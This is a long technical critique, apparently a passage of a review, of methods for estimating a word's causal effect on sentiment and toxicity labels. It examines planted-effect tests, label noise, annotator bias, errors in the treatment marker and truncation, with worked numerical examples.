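The linear head with joint training came closest to the planted effects overall. The fully connected head estimated almost no effect under joint training, and under alternating training it got the sign of both negative effects wrong. A convolutional head also failed. But if the only planted effect had been +50, the fully connected head with alternating training would have looked best, because its estimate was off by only 1.2 points.

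Classification accuracy also doesn't show which architecture estimates effects well. The best classifier in early experiments reached 87.4% accuracy on the IMDb test reviews, but its fully connected heads and partly trainable encoder both spoiled the effect estimates.

Frees and Pollack preferred alternating training for their analysis of "love" because its estimates varied less from run to run, although they were less accurate. For all four planted effects, the true value lay outside the range of the linear head's estimates, so averaging more runs would not remove the error they share.

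The test of alternating training was also small. It used 500 reviews, the word "cranberry" and 10 passes through the data, whereas the analysis of "love" used all the reviews and 30 passes. One of the three settings in that analysis gave L_effect, the loss term that ties the classifier's response to the estimated effect, a coefficient of 0.1, but the test had tried only 0 and 0.01. No published test shows whether alternating training would do better or worse on 20,000 reviews.

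### What random assignment can test

The treated reviews are a random half, so they are no more positive in tone than the others, and comparing the two groups needs no correction. Step 4 flips labels until the difference in means equals the planted effect. That difference, calculated without using the text, would therefore recover every planted effect exactly, whereas *CausalSent* missed them by 2 to 11 points at its best.

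With the real word, by contrast, the difference in means is 18.4 points and the estimate is 2.9. The method is meant to make this kind of correction, but in the "asparagus" test the difference in means doesn't need it.

The test measures how readily a model learns to respond to an inserted mark. Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2021) used random assignment to measure this in *Interpreting the Robustness of Neural NLP Models to Textual Perturbations*. They gave texts random labels, altered the texts with one of the labels, and trained models to predict the label. The labels were unrelated to the original texts, so only the alteration could help a model predict them. On IMDb, four models learned to detect letters replaced by digits much more easily, on average, than misplaced spaces. Success with one conspicuous word at the start of a review may likewise not carry over to a common word in the middle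 of a sentence.

The test may not even show that the Riesz weights work. When half of the reviews are treated at random, the ideal weights are simply 2 and −2. Suppose the learned weights are c times the ideal ones. If the edits are clean, the formula for the doubly robust estimate becomes

doubly robust estimate = (1 − c) × direct estimate + c × difference in means

With the right weights, c is 1 and the estimate equals the planted effect, even if the model of the labels is poor. But the fully connected head with joint training gave an estimate of 3.0 points when the planted effect was 50, so c was at most 0.06 unless the head's direct estimate was negative.

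Frees and Pollack got the weights from a separate linear head, which they used with both types of label head. The encoder was frozen, so the choice of label head could not affect the weights. The correction was therefore probably just as weak in the successful version, and if so, almost all of that version's accuracy came from the direct estimate. This calculation is rough because the edited texts contain masks. Publishing the direct estimates and average weights alongside the final estimates would show whether it is right.

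Frees and Pollack also repeated the test on Civil Comments without retuning the model. The model got the direction and relative size of the effects right but overestimated them by a factor of about 1.5 to 3, so a planted effect of 25 points would come out at roughly 38 to 75. They call this error unacceptable and suspect that the loss coefficients and the learning rate did not suit the larger dataset and shorter texts. Weights that are too large would also inflate the estimates. In the formula above, a c of 3 triples the effect if the direct estimate is near zero.

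The failure on Civil Comments is more informative than the success on IMDb, because Civil Comments was the only dataset on which Frees and Pollack tried a finished design. On IMDb, they chose the architecture by testing many versions against planted effects, and the errors they report come from the same kind of test.

### The comparison between the two systems

Frees and Pollack conclude that *CausalSent* reduces errors two- to threefold. They divide each mean absolute error by the planted effect and get 9.7% to 22.4% for the linear head with joint training, compared with 31.2% to 59.1% for the older method. The older method's figures are the Riesz errors for DistilBERT with 1% reversed. Other rows of the same results support a different conclusion.

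| Method and test | Error relative to the planted effect |
|---|---|
| *CausalSent*, average error of single runs | 9.7–22.4% |
| *CausalSent*, error of the average estimate | 5.2–9.6% |
| Older method, DistilBERT, 1% reversed | 31.2–59.1% |
| Older method, BERT, 1% reversed | 2.1–26.8% |
| Older method, DistilBERT, 10% reversed | 4.8–11.1% |
| Older method, BERT, 10% reversed | 0.2–8.8% |

It is reasonable to use the DistilBERT figures because *CausalSent* also has a DistilBERT encoder. But with BERT, the relative errors at 1% are about 27%, 2% and 3% for planted effects of 10, 30 and 50 points, respectively.

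The choice of 1% is harder to defend. Frees and Pollack picked it because natural overlap in IMDb reviews is poor, but random assignment gave their test ideal overlap, equivalent to reversing 50% of the assignments. The older test's closest setting to that is 10%, where the older method was about as accurate as *CausalSent* even though it also had to remove confounding.

The 59.1% error is a miss of 5.9 points on a planted effect of only 10 points, hardly larger than the 5.5 points by which *CausalSent* missed a planted effect of −50. If the older table does report errors of the mean, the fair figures for *CausalSent* are those in the second row of the table, which are better than the published ones. The two systems also ran on different datasets. For these reasons, we can't tell from the published results which system is more accurate.

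### Limits of the confounded test

Bansal and Sharma's test is the more demanding one, but it is still easier than real text because a single yes-or-no property accounts for all the confounding. DistilBERT learned that property in a few hundred training steps, so an estimator built on DistilBERT should find it again. Keith and colleagues warn that researchers may inadvertently build tests around properties that their own method will recover.

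The treatment word is also always at the front, the planted effects are all positive, and the confounding biases estimates in the same direction as the effect. An estimator that tends to give low estimates could therefore appear to correct for confounding, and testing it on planted negative effects would reveal the error.

### A better test

A better test would let the researcher choose how strongly the treatment depends on the text. *Using Text-Based Causal Inference to Disentangle Factors Influencing Online Review Ratings* (2026) controls this with one number, p. Texts of one class receive the treatment with probability 1 − p and texts of the other with probability p, so there is no confounding at p = 0.5 and strong confounding near 0 or 1. The confounding passage goes at the beginning of the text, at the end or at a break in between. *Adjusting for Confounders with Text* (2020) has five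 tasks with graded levels of difficulty, in which invented posts about major life events appear in real users' Reddit and Twitter histories.

*Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment* (2026) allows several confounders at once. Features such as a text's topics raise or lower the probability of treatment, and the estimators are not given these features.

All three designs assign the treatment artificially. For a word, it is better to leave it where writers put it and invent only the labels. *Adapting Text Embeddings for Causal Inference* (2019) simulates outcomes for real treatments from the formula

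Y = T + b × (π − 0.5) + noise

where π is the share of treated texts among those with the same confounders, such as the same Reddit forum. The planted effect is 1, and a larger b makes the raw difference more misleading. Neubrander and colleagues likewise kept the sentiment words in Amazon reviews and simulated the outcomes. A version for "love" could work like this:

1. Train a classifier that counts every word except "love" and its variants, and let q(X) be its probability of a positive label. Because it ignores the word altogether, no mask can give the treatment away.
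2. Leave the reviews unchanged, with T = 1 for those that contain "love".
3. To plant a positive effect τ, draw each label with probability (1 − τ)q(X) + τT. For a negative effect of the same size, use (1 − τ)q(X) + τ(1 − T).
4. Calculate the raw difference, the direct estimate and the doubly robust estimate.
5. Repeat with new labels, other words, both signs and a planted effect of zero.

The effect is the same in every review, so both the ATT and the ATE are known. Researchers could therefore check ATT estimates against the true value, which Frees and Pollack could not do.

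Suppose q(X) is 18 points higher on average in reviews with "love". The raw difference is then 18 points for a planted effect of zero, 20.5 for an effect of 3 and 14.5 for an effect of −3. In each case, an estimator has to remove about 18 points to recover the planted effect. The planted effect of zero is the most important case, because if an estimator returns 3 points there, we cannot use it to distinguish an effect of 2.9 from no effect. The smallest effect planted in either of the published tests was 10 points.

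Including the raw difference also shows whether a method adjusts for confounding. Neubrander and colleagues tested TextCause, an earlier DistilBERT-based estimator, on yes-or-no outcomes. Its bias was 0.153 under weak confounding and 0.237 under strong confounding, compared with 0.151 and 0.235 for the raw difference, so TextCause removed none of the bias from confounding.

Three runs per setting are too few. If estimates vary by 3 points from run to run, it takes about 36 runs to measure the average error to within 1 point. That many runs take little computing with a frozen encoder, but Bansal and Sharma, who trained the whole encoder, needed about an hour of computing per experiment. Zhang and Cai repeated their simulation 200 times and reported the average absolute error, the spread of the estimates and the coverage of the confidence intervals separately, so readers can't confuse the error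 of a run with the error of the mean. Testing one word is also not enough. By comparison, *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* generated texts for 81 features, using three datasets and three language models.

Invented labels are still simpler than the labels people give, and a constant effect is unrealistic for a word used in as many ways as "love". *Proximal Causal Inference With Text Data* (2024) mentions a more realistic approach, which starts with a randomised trial and discards some of the data to create confounding. Here, annotators would label reviews in which a coin toss had decided whether "love" appeared, and the difference in mean label between reviews with and without the word would give the true effect. The researcher would then discard most of the cold reviews with the word and most of the warm reviews without it, and check whether the estimator finds the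 same effect in the remaining reviews.

Keith and colleagues propose a competition to stop researchers from tuning a method to the answer. One group creates the data, and other groups estimate the effect without knowing how the data were created. A single team can get part of this benefit by using some words and planted effects to choose its architecture, then reporting the errors for words it set aside.

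## What does label noise do to the estimate?

When the word being tested is real, the labels come from people, who misread sarcasm and react to words they dislike. Mistakes unrelated to the word shrink its measured effect, while mistakes the word provokes can make it appear to have an effect when it has none. In tests with planted effects, the experimenter decides which labels count as correct and may change some on purpose to plant the effect. Those changes need to be treated separately from labeling mistakes.

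### Errors unrelated to the word

Suppose each text has a correct label, which the annotators sometimes get wrong. Their sensitivity is the probability that they give a 1 to a text whose correct label is 1, and their specificity is the probability that they give a 0 to a text whose correct label is 0. If q is the share of texts whose correct label is 1, the share that receive a 1 is

sensitivity × q + (1 − specificity) × (1 − q)

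= (1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × q

Adding the word to every text changes q by the true effect and leaves everything else in the second line alone. Hence

measured effect = true effect × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If annotators mislabel 10% of the texts in each class, the multiplier is 0.9 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.8, and a true effect of 0.10 becomes 0.08. The multiplier is zero if annotators guess at random, so errors of this kind cannot reverse the sign of an effect unless annotators do worse than guessing. The errors also increase the number of texts needed, because detecting an effect of 0.08 takes about 1.6 times as many texts as detecting one of 0.10.

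The error rates can depend on the rest of the text, as long as the word itself doesn't change them. Each text's effect is then scaled down by its own multiplier, and the average can shrink by more than the overall error rate suggests. For example, suppose a third of reviews are ambiguous, and annotators get 30% of those wrong in each direction but label the rest correctly. The overall error rate is 10%, but if the word matters only in the ambiguous reviews, the multiplier is 0.4 and a true effect of 0.10 becomes 0.04.

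### Errors that depend on the word

Now suppose that a word has no effect on whether a comment is toxic, and that 20% of comments are toxic with or without it. Annotators recognise all the toxic comments, but they also wrongly flag 15% of harmless comments that contain the word and 5% of those that don't.

| Comments | Toxic | Harmless but flagged | Total labelled toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the word | 0.20 | 0.80 × 0.15 = 0.12 | 0.32 |
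| Without the word | 0.20 | 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.04 | 0.24 |

The measured effect is 0.08, although the true effect is zero.

Adjusting for the rest of the text doesn't help, because it only removes other differences between comments with the word and comments without it, and here there are none. Annotators still flag two comments at different rates when the comments are identical apart from the word. The result would be 0.08 even if the word were assigned to comments at random.

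The value 0.08 is correct as a measure of how much the word changes the labels these annotators give, but not as a measure of its effect on whether a comment is toxic. Bansal and Sharma treat a clearly positive estimate as a possible sign of annotator bias for words such as "gay", which they think should have no effect on toxicity. Confounding that the estimator failed to remove could also produce such an estimate, so this inference depends on how well the estimator adjusts for confounding.

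A more accurate classifier doesn't correct for label noise, because it also learns the annotators' habits. Chong, Hong and Manning (2022), in *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, trained models to tag parts of speech in tweets after replacing up to 20% of the labels. The models remained accurate on correctly labelled test data when the wrong labels were random, but when they came from human annotators, that accuracy fell steadily as the errors increased, while accuracy on equally faulty test labels appeared to rise. The human errors were related to the text, so the models could learn them.

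Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) found something similar with images in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*. Larger models agreed with the wrong labels on mislabelled pictures more often than smaller models did.

### From votes to labels in Civil Comments

*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) reports that annotators rated each Civil Comments comment "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" or "Not Toxic". A comment's toxicity score is the share of annotators who called it toxic. Sources differ on the number of annotators. *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023) reports 10 per comment, and more than 100 for some, while VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI* reports 3 to 10, and up to thousands for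 some.

The usual rule counts a comment as toxic if its score is at least 0.5. In Hugging Face's *Toxic Conversation*, a version of the dataset that follows this rule, about 8% of the comments are toxic. Frees and Pollack count any score above 0, which makes 30% of the comments toxic. For nearly three quarters of the comments they call toxic, fewer than half of the annotators agreed with that label.

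The choice of rule for combining annotators' votes can greatly magnify errors that depend on the word. Suppose 10 annotators vote independently, and each mislabels 15% of harmless comments that contain the word and 5% of those that don't, as in the example above. The true effect is still zero, and toxic comments still always get the right label.

| Outcome | Harmless without the word | Harmless with the word | Measured effect |
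|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic if at least 1 of 10 says so | 40% toxic | 80% toxic | 0.32 |
| Toxic if at least 5 of 10 say so | under 0.01% toxic | 1% toxic | 0.008 |
| Average score, no threshold | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

With a threshold of 0, a single hasty vote is enough to flag a comment, and the false effect is four times as large as with one annotator. Requiring half of the votes nearly removes the false effect, but only if the annotators make different mistakes. If all ten share a prejudice and flag the same 15% of harmless comments, the false effect is 0.08 under every rule.

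The threshold of 0 also makes the label depend on how many annotators rated the comment. If each annotator has a 5% error rate, a harmless comment has a 14% chance of getting at least one false vote from 3 annotators and a 99% chance from 100. If comments with a particular word tended to get more annotators, that alone would give the word an apparent effect.

The low threshold is defensible as a different definition of toxicity, under which a comment is toxic if anyone objects to it. Researchers who use it should state that definition and not compare their estimates with ones that use the majority rule.

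### Who the annotators are

*Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022) tested whether annotators' identities affect their ratings. Three groups of Americans rated the same 25,500 comments from Civil Comments. One group identified as African American, one as LGBTQ, and a control group as neither. Two thirds of the comments were sampled from those that mentioned one of the two identities. Five people from each group rated each comment on a four-point scale.

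The African American group's average rating differed from the control group's by at least one point on just over 12% of the comments, and the figure for the LGBTQ group was almost the same. Some gaps of this size would occur by chance, since each average comes from five people. But chance doesn't explain why about 71% of the comments with a large gap mentioned an identity, compared with about 49% of those with no gap.

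The disagreements went in both directions, so the groups' overall ratings were close. The control group's odds of calling a comment toxic were about 4% lower than the LGBTQ group's and did not differ significantly from the African American group's. However, the control group labelled more of the comments with the largest gaps as toxic than either other group did. An identity word's effect on the label may therefore depend on who labels the comments, even when the groups find about the same share toxic. Goyal and colleagues did not estimate effects for individual words, so how much the effect depends on the labellers is unknown.

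Expert annotators may not solve the problem. Goyal and colleagues cite earlier research in which a classifier trained on experts' labels flagged "Black-aligned" tweets as sexist at nearly twice the rate of "White-aligned" ones. The gap may reflect dialect, but it could also come from other differences between the tweets.

### Wrong labels in film reviews

Film reviews have fewer label errors. Northcutt and colleagues used a program to flag the 1,310 labels that looked most doubtful among the 25,000 in the IMDb test set. Five crowdworkers then read each flagged review. In 725 cases, or 2.9% of the test set, fewer than three of the five supported the original label. A majority chose the opposite label in only 173 of these cases, and the workers couldn't agree on the rest.

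Chong and colleagues suspected that some workers hadn't read the reviews properly, so they repeated the check on the same 1,310 reviews with stricter controls. Agreement between workers rose considerably. In the second check, 183 labels were clearly wrong, 358 had no majority, and 769 were correct. It confirmed the error in only 105 of the 173 labels that the first check had found clearly wrong, so even careful relabelling produces some errors.

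If errors are unrelated to the word, these error rates hardly change the estimate. Counting all 541 disputed or wrong labels as errors gives a rate of 2.2%. With that rate in each direction, the multiplier is about 0.96, and correcting for it would raise the published estimate for "love" from 2.9 to 3.0 percentage points. The true error rate is probably somewhat higher, because nobody checked the reviews that the program didn't flag.

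Errors related to the word are a greater concern when the effect is this small. Suppose 3% of negative reviews with "love" are wrongly labeled positive, compared with 1% of those without it. If half of all reviews are negative, this adds one percentage point to the measured effect, about a third of the 2.9 points. The label errors that Chong and colleagues print suggest that something like this could happen. One review labeled positive praises a film's production and soundtrack but calls the film a disappointment. If "love" is more common in such mixed reviews because the writer loved some part of the film, adjusting for the rest of the text would remove much of the bias, but not any part that the word itself caused.

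### Labels changed on purpose

Frees and Pollack plant an effect by flipping labels in a set of n reviews, half of them treated. Each flip changes the difference between the two halves' shares of positive labels by 2/n, so planting an effect of τ takes τ × n/2 flips, or τ/2 of all labels. For an effect of 0.5, that is a quarter of the labels.

When the planted effect is positive, only negative labels can be flipped in the treated half, and only positive labels in the untreated half. Let a be the share of negative reviews flipped in the treated half, and b the share of positive reviews flipped in the untreated half. The word's effect is then a on originally negative reviews and b on originally positive ones. If the original labels are balanced, the average effect is (a + b)/2.

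Dividing the flips equally gives a = b = 0.5, so the word has the same average effect on both kinds of review. Making all the flips in the treated half gives a = 1 and b = 0, so the word turns every negative review positive and does nothing to the positive ones, yet the average effect is still 0.5. The published algorithm allows either arrangement. An uneven split conflicts with the loss term L_effect, which pushes the word towards the same effect in every text. An uneven split also makes the average effect depend on the mix of reviews, so the planted effect would be different in a sample with fewer negative ones.

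The flips act as noise for everything except the word. Before the flips, a review's original sentiment determined its label. After an even split of flips for an effect of 0.5, original sentiment changes the chance of a positive label by only 50 percentage points in each half. The model has to learn the tone of a review from labels that tone now predicts half as well, but the word's effect doesn't shrink, because the flips created it.

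Bansal and Sharma flip labels for a different purpose, which is to label the edited texts they add to a classifier's training data. When an edit adds a word with a positive effect τ, they keep every label of 1 and change a label of 0 with probability τ/p₂, where p₂ is the share of texts without the word that have a label of 0. If τ is 0.10 and p₂ is 0.80, one in eight labels of 0 changes. When an edit removes the word, only labels of 1 can change. They give the probability as τ/p₂ again, but the same reasoning gives τ/p₁, where p₁ is the share of texts with the word that have a label of 1. The average label changes by the right amount, but all of the changes fall on texts with one of the two labels, regardless of what the texts are about.

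### Why noisy labels don't explain the overestimates

On Civil Comments, Frees and Pollack overestimated planted effects by a factor of 1.5 to 3. Inaccurate labels are a poor explanation for this, even though the researchers count a single vote as toxicity. They plant an effect by flipping labels until the difference between the two halves reaches the target, however inaccurate the original labels are. They then train the estimator on the final labels and compare its estimate with the effect in those same labels, not in a more accurate set.

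Label noise would also have made these estimates too small, but they were too large. The experimenters added "asparagus" to randomly chosen comments after the annotation was over, so the original errors cannot depend on the word, and errors unrelated to the word shrink its estimated effect.

Noisy labels could still indirectly harm the estimate by making tone harder to learn, and so worsen the model of the labels. But with random assignment and correct weights, the doubly robust estimate would be right even if that model were poor. The overestimates must therefore come from the weights, the edits or the training.

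### Errors in the treatment marker

The record of which texts received the treatment can be wrong too. Pryzant, Card and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties*, study treatments such as politeness, which a program can detect only imperfectly. They distinguish the property that a reader perceives from a marker that a word list or classifier supplies. Let ε₀ be the share of marked texts that lack the property, and ε₁ the share of unmarked texts that have it, among texts with the same other content. They prove that

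measured effect = average of [effect × (1 − ε₀ − ε₁)]

This formula resembles the one for label errors, but its error rates are shares of the marked and unmarked texts rather than of the texts with and without the property. It requires adjusting for confounding content in the text, and the marker must have no bearing on the outcome beyond what it indicates about the property.

A string such as "love" is an exact marker if the treatment is the string itself, but a poor one if the treatment is praise for the film. Suppose 60% of the reviews that contain the string don't use it to praise the film, and 5% of the other reviews express the same praise in other words. The multiplier is then 1 − 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.35, so if praise has an effect of 10 percentage points, the estimate for the string would be 3.5 points. Frees and Pollack noticed that "love" seldom refers to the film in their samples, so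 the string could have a small average effect even if "I love this film" has a large one.

Pryzant and colleagues conclude that marker errors are benign because they only shrink the estimated effect. This is true if the marker does better than chance and the effect has the same sign in every text. If the sign varies between texts, the estimate can have the wrong sign. Suppose the effect is 0.10 in half of the texts, where the marker's error rates ε₀ and ε₁ sum to 0.8, and −0.05 in the other half, where the marker is perfect. The true average effect is 0.025, but the errors shrink the 0.10 to 0.02, so the measured average is 0.5 × 0.02 − 0.5 × 0.05 = −0.015.

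The estimator TextCause includes a correction for label noise. It relies on the assumption that a word list rarely marks a text by mistake but misses many texts with the property. TextCause therefore trains a simple classifier to predict the word list's label from the whole text, and also marks any text that the classifier rates as more likely than not to have the property. It then uses DistilBERT to adjust for the text.

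One test of TextCause used Amazon music reviews, with simulated clicks as the outcome and positive sentiment as the treatment. In one setting, the true effect was 9.9 percentage points. The word list alone gave an estimate of 6.7, and TextCause gave 9.4. Over eight settings, TextCause's average error was 0.37 points. However, TextCause received the simulated confounder, whether the product was a CD, as a separate input. In the four settings with strong confounding, its estimates were slightly above the true effect, which marker errors alone cannot explain.

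In a harder test, the true effect was −15 points, and the word list gave +6.3. TextCause gave +0.5, which is closer but still shows almost no effect. Pryzant and colleagues also found that no method recovered the effect well once the marker's accuracy fell below 80%.

### Correcting with a small, careful sample

If a researcher knows the annotators' sensitivity and specificity, and these are the same for texts with and without the word, dividing the estimate by (sensitivity + specificity − 1) undoes the shrinkage. The researcher can estimate the two rates by having careful annotators relabel a random sample of texts. The sample needs enough texts with and without the word to check that each rate is the same in both groups.

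When they differ, a more general correction is available. Let Y* be the careful label, Y the original one, and α₀ the ideal weight from the doubly robust estimate. Because the effect is a weighted average of labels,

effect on Y* = effect on Y + E[α₀(Z) × (Y* − Y)]

The original labels give the first term for the whole collection, and the relabelled sample gives the second. In the example with a false effect of 0.08, careful labels would be lower than the original ones by an average of 0.12 for comments with the word and 0.04 for the others. The correction is −0.12 − (−0.04) = −0.08, which brings the effect to zero.

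Relabelling a sample works for any pattern of errors, but a small sample gives an imprecise estimate. If relabelling changes 3% of labels, and the mean squared weight is 7.6 as in the example with warm and cold reviews, the standard error from 1,000 relabelled texts is about √(7.6 × 0.03/1,000), or 1.5 percentage points. The 95% interval is then ±3 points, as wide as the effect of "love". Narrowing it to ±1 point would take about 9,000 texts.

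The texts relabeled for this correction must be a random sample, or the researcher must know each text's chance of selection and weight it accordingly. Both checks on IMDb began by relabeling only the texts where a model's prediction differed from the label. That takes less work and is a good way to clean a dataset, but it gives a poor estimate of the correction. If annotators consistently overreact to a word, a model trained on their labels will learn the same pattern, and its predictions will match the wrong labels. Chong and colleagues found that human errors were harder to detect this way than random errors.

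The same approach applies to the treatment marker. People can read a sample of texts and record whether each one really has the property. Pryzant and colleagues tested an estimator of this kind, and its average error was only 0.13 points, but they gave it the marker's true error rates. Estimating those rates from a small sample would add uncertainty. Keith and colleagues say the related problem of errors in confounders measured from text is unsolved, and suggest using methods from the statistical literature on measurement error.

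For toxicity, a researcher must also decide whose careful labels to use. The rater groups in Goyal and colleagues' study disagreed most about comments that mention identities, and averaging their ratings would hide that disagreement. The study's published data include all 382,500 individual ratings, so a researcher could estimate an identity word's effect separately for each group and report the range.

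## What does truncation do to the estimate?

People label whole texts, but a classifier often receives only the beginning. BERT and DistilBERT accept at most 512 tokens, including two markers that the program adds, and researchers can set a lower limit to save computing. The program drops everything after the limit. Bansal and Sharma set the limit at 256 tokens. Frees and Pollack use 150 in their tests with planted effects but 400 for "love" in real reviews, so they never tested their method at the length used for the 2.9-point estimate.

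### How much text goes unread

Half of the IMDb training reviews have more than about 215 tokens, a tenth have more than 569, and the longest has 3,084, according to *ERNIE-Doc* (2020). *How to Fine-Tune BERT for Text Classification?* (Sun, Qiu and colleagues, 2019) reports that reviews average 292 tokens and that 12.7% exceed 512. *Longformer* (2020) reports that 13.6% do.

A log-normal curve, a common shape for skewed quantities such as text lengths, fits these figures well and gives the following rough estimates for the limits in use. The entries for 150 rely on the median and average instead, because the published percentiles don't cover the shorter reviews.

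| Limit in tokens | Reviews longer than the limit | Share of all tokens beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | well over half | at least 49% |
| 256 | 41% | 33% |
| 400 | 21% | 19% |
| 512 | 13% | 12% |

Truncation removes less text from Civil Comments. *Improved Text Classification via Test-Time Augmentation* (2022) reports that the longest comment in one version of the dataset, which has 448,000 comments, is 315 words. Truncation is therefore unlikely to explain Frees and Pollack's overestimates on that dataset.

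### A word after the cut

Suppose a classifier reads only eight tokens. Review C is "the plot drags but the two leads are people I love", and review D is "a tired script but the cast is wonderful". The table shows what the classifier receives.

| Review and order of steps | With "love" | Without "love" |
|---|---|---|
| C, search and edit before cutting | the · plot · drags · but · the · two · leads · are | the · plot · drags · but · the · two · leads · are |
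| C, cut before searching | love · the · plot · drags · but · the · two · leads | the · plot · drags · but · the · two · leads · are |
| D, either order | love · a · tired · script · but · the · cast · is | a · tired · script · but · the · cast · is · wonderful |

In the first row, the program finds "love" in the full review and masks it, but the word comes after the point where the review is truncated. The classifier therefore receives the same input twice, and the difference in its output is zero. If first occurrences of "love" are spread evenly over 300 tokens and the classifier receives only the first 150, half of the treated reviews give a difference of zero. M, the average change from masking, then falls from 0.06 to 0.03.

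The treated version of the same review also has no "love" left after truncation. The rule prepends the word only where it is absent, and the full review already contains it, past the cutoff.

Zero is the correct estimate of the effect on a fixed classifier, because a program that stops at token 150 cannot respond to token 200. But it is wrong as an estimate of the effect on the label, since a person who reads review C to the end sees that the writer loves the leads.

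If the program truncates first, as in the second row, it counts review C as untreated and prepends "love". The two versions now differ in the text the model receives, but another error remains because some of the texts used as examples without the word originally contained it. Review C's label, for example, reflects the "love" that was cut.

Suppose "love" raises the share of positive labels from 0.50 to 0.60 wherever it occurs. It is visible in 20% of reviews, present only after the cut in another 20%, and absent from the remaining 60%. Nothing else differs between the groups. Among reviews with no visible "love", a quarter contain it after the cut, so their share of positive labels is

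0.25 × 0.60 + 0.75 × 0.50 = 0.525

A model trained on the visible text therefore learns an effect of 0.60 − 0.525 = 0.075, so truncation has removed a quarter of the true effect. If the program searched the full reviews, a fifth of the pairs are also identical, and the average falls to 0.8 × 0.075 = 0.06, a loss of 40%.

The doubly robust correction doesn't help. A pair whose two texts are identical contributes zero to both α(X, 1) − α(X, 0) and g(X, 1) − g(X, 0). The Riesz loss therefore produces weights that are a fifth too small, and the weighted estimate is also 0.06.

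One remedy is to discard the reviews in which the word occurs only after the cut. In the example, the estimate becomes 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10, the true effect. But this removes mostly long reviews, so the estimate applies to a somewhat different collection.

### What falls off the end

Review D fills the window exactly, so prepending "love" pushes out "wonderful". The classifier's output may therefore fall even if "love" by itself would raise it.

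The error from truncation is probably small on average. The last token in a 150-token window is seldom as important as "wonderful", and the effects of dropping tokens from favourable and unfavourable reviews partly cancel. The error grows with the length of the inserted phrase, and even a single rare word such as "asparagus" may take up several tokens. Replacing "fall in love" with a single mask instead brings two previously truncated tokens into the window.

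The neutral-word control, which matches words by token count, removes most of this error. A simpler solution is to truncate the original text before editing it and let the edited version run slightly over the limit. This is possible with limits of 150, 256 or 400 tokens because the model accepts 512.

### The order of steps

The next table compares three possible orders. The last column shows the estimate for the example above, where the true effect is 10 points.

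| Order | Review with "love" only after the cut | Ends of a full-length pair | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, edit, cut | identical pair | differ | 6 points |
| Search, cut, edit | identical pair | match | 6 points |
| Cut, search, edit | counts as untreated | match | 7.5 points |

The third order is the best of these, provided the program doesn't truncate the text again after the edit. Frees and Pollack list tokenizing as their first step, before choosing the phrase and building the pairs. Tokenizers often truncate at the same time, which would give the third order, but they don't specify when they truncate or whether the search covers the full review. Their code is public, so readers can check which version of the text the search receives.

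Truncation may also matter in Bansal and Sharma's IMDb experiment, because it is unclear where they put the treatment word. They describe replacing a high rating such as "8/" with "Treated", which suggests that the word stays where the rating was, but elsewhere they write that they put the treatment word at the front in all their datasets. A rating is often the last thing in a review, so a limit of 256 tokens would remove "Treated" from many of the longer reviews unless it was moved to the front.

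### Confounding beyond the cut

A writer who ends a text with "a masterpiece" is more likely to have used "love" earlier. If truncation removes the ending from the model's input, the model cannot adjust for it.

In the invented collection of warm and cold reviews, the true effect was 0.03 and the raw difference was 0.23. Suppose that "love" is always visible, but that half of the reviews, chosen at random, reveal their tone only after the cut. The model can adjust for tone in the other half, where it finds 0.03. In the half with no visible tone, it finds the raw difference. The estimate is then

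0.5 × 0.03 + 0.5 × 0.23 = 0.13

This error inflates the estimate, whereas a treatment word after the cutoff shrinks it. The two effects could cancel, so a plausible estimate isn't evidence that truncation caused no errors.

The inflation is the greater worry for the published estimate. Suppose a quarter of reviews contain "love", and 19% of those contain it only after token 400. The share would be 19% if the word occurred at most once per review and was equally likely at every position, and lower if some reviews repeated it, since only one use has to be visible. The calculation from the previous example then gives a loss of about 10%, and correcting for it would raise the estimate from 2.9 points to 3.2. But if the limit hid the tone of just one review in ten, the bias would be 0.1 × 0.20, or 2 points, in a collection like the invented one.

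### Does the start or the end matter more?

Truncation hides more or less of a review's tone depending on where the reviewer puts the verdict. Sun and colleagues provide indirect evidence from IMDb. They trained BERT on different parts of the reviews and measured its error rate on the 25,000 test reviews.

| Part of the review | Test error |
|---|---|
| First 510 tokens | 5.63% |
| Last 510 tokens | 5.44% |
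| First 128 and last 382 tokens | 5.42% |
| All of it in pieces, averaged | 5.89% |
| All of it in pieces, combined with learned weights | 5.49% |

Keeping the start and end of a review instead of only the start avoided about 50 errors. Only about one review in eight is long enough for the choice to matter, so if all of the gain came from those reviews, their error rate fell by roughly 1.7 points. This fits the earlier suggestion that opinions tend to come near the end, but chance variation between training runs could account for much of such a small difference.

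Other models also gain little from more text on IMDb. *Longformer* reports smaller improvements there than on tasks that require long context. *ERNIE-Doc* processes documents in segments. In an ablation of a small version, removing the mechanism that carries information from one segment to the next lowered accuracy on IMDb by 0.5 points. The same change lowered the score on HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset whose evidence is scattered over several documents, by 12.5 points.

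*DocBERT* (2019) found the opposite. Lowering the token limit on its IMDb data drastically reduced accuracy, and at 256 tokens BERT did worse than a much smaller network of an older type. The results probably differ because *DocBERT* uses a different IMDb collection, with ten classes instead of two. The first few hundred tokens may be enough to distinguish a positive review from a negative one, but not a rating of 7 from a rating of 8.

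These results make it likely that 400 tokens are enough to show the general tone of most reviews. They are weaker evidence that 150 tokens are enough, a limit that Sun and colleagues didn't test. High accuracy also doesn't guarantee a good estimate of the word's effect.

Keeping the end also creates a problem for the prepend-and-mask rule. If the program prepends "love" to a long review and then keeps the last 510 tokens, it cuts off the word it just added. The program can avoid this by keeping both ends or by truncating before it edits the text.

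### Why the planted-effect tests miss these errors

Truncation that keeps the start of a text doesn't remove a word at the front. In the tests with "asparagus", the model therefore received the treatment word in every treated review, even though it received only 150 tokens. Random assignment also prevents words after the cut from confounding the estimate. Of these errors, only the loss of a few tokens at the end can occur. Bansal and Sharma's test does include confounding, but it also always puts "Treated" or "Untreated" at the front.

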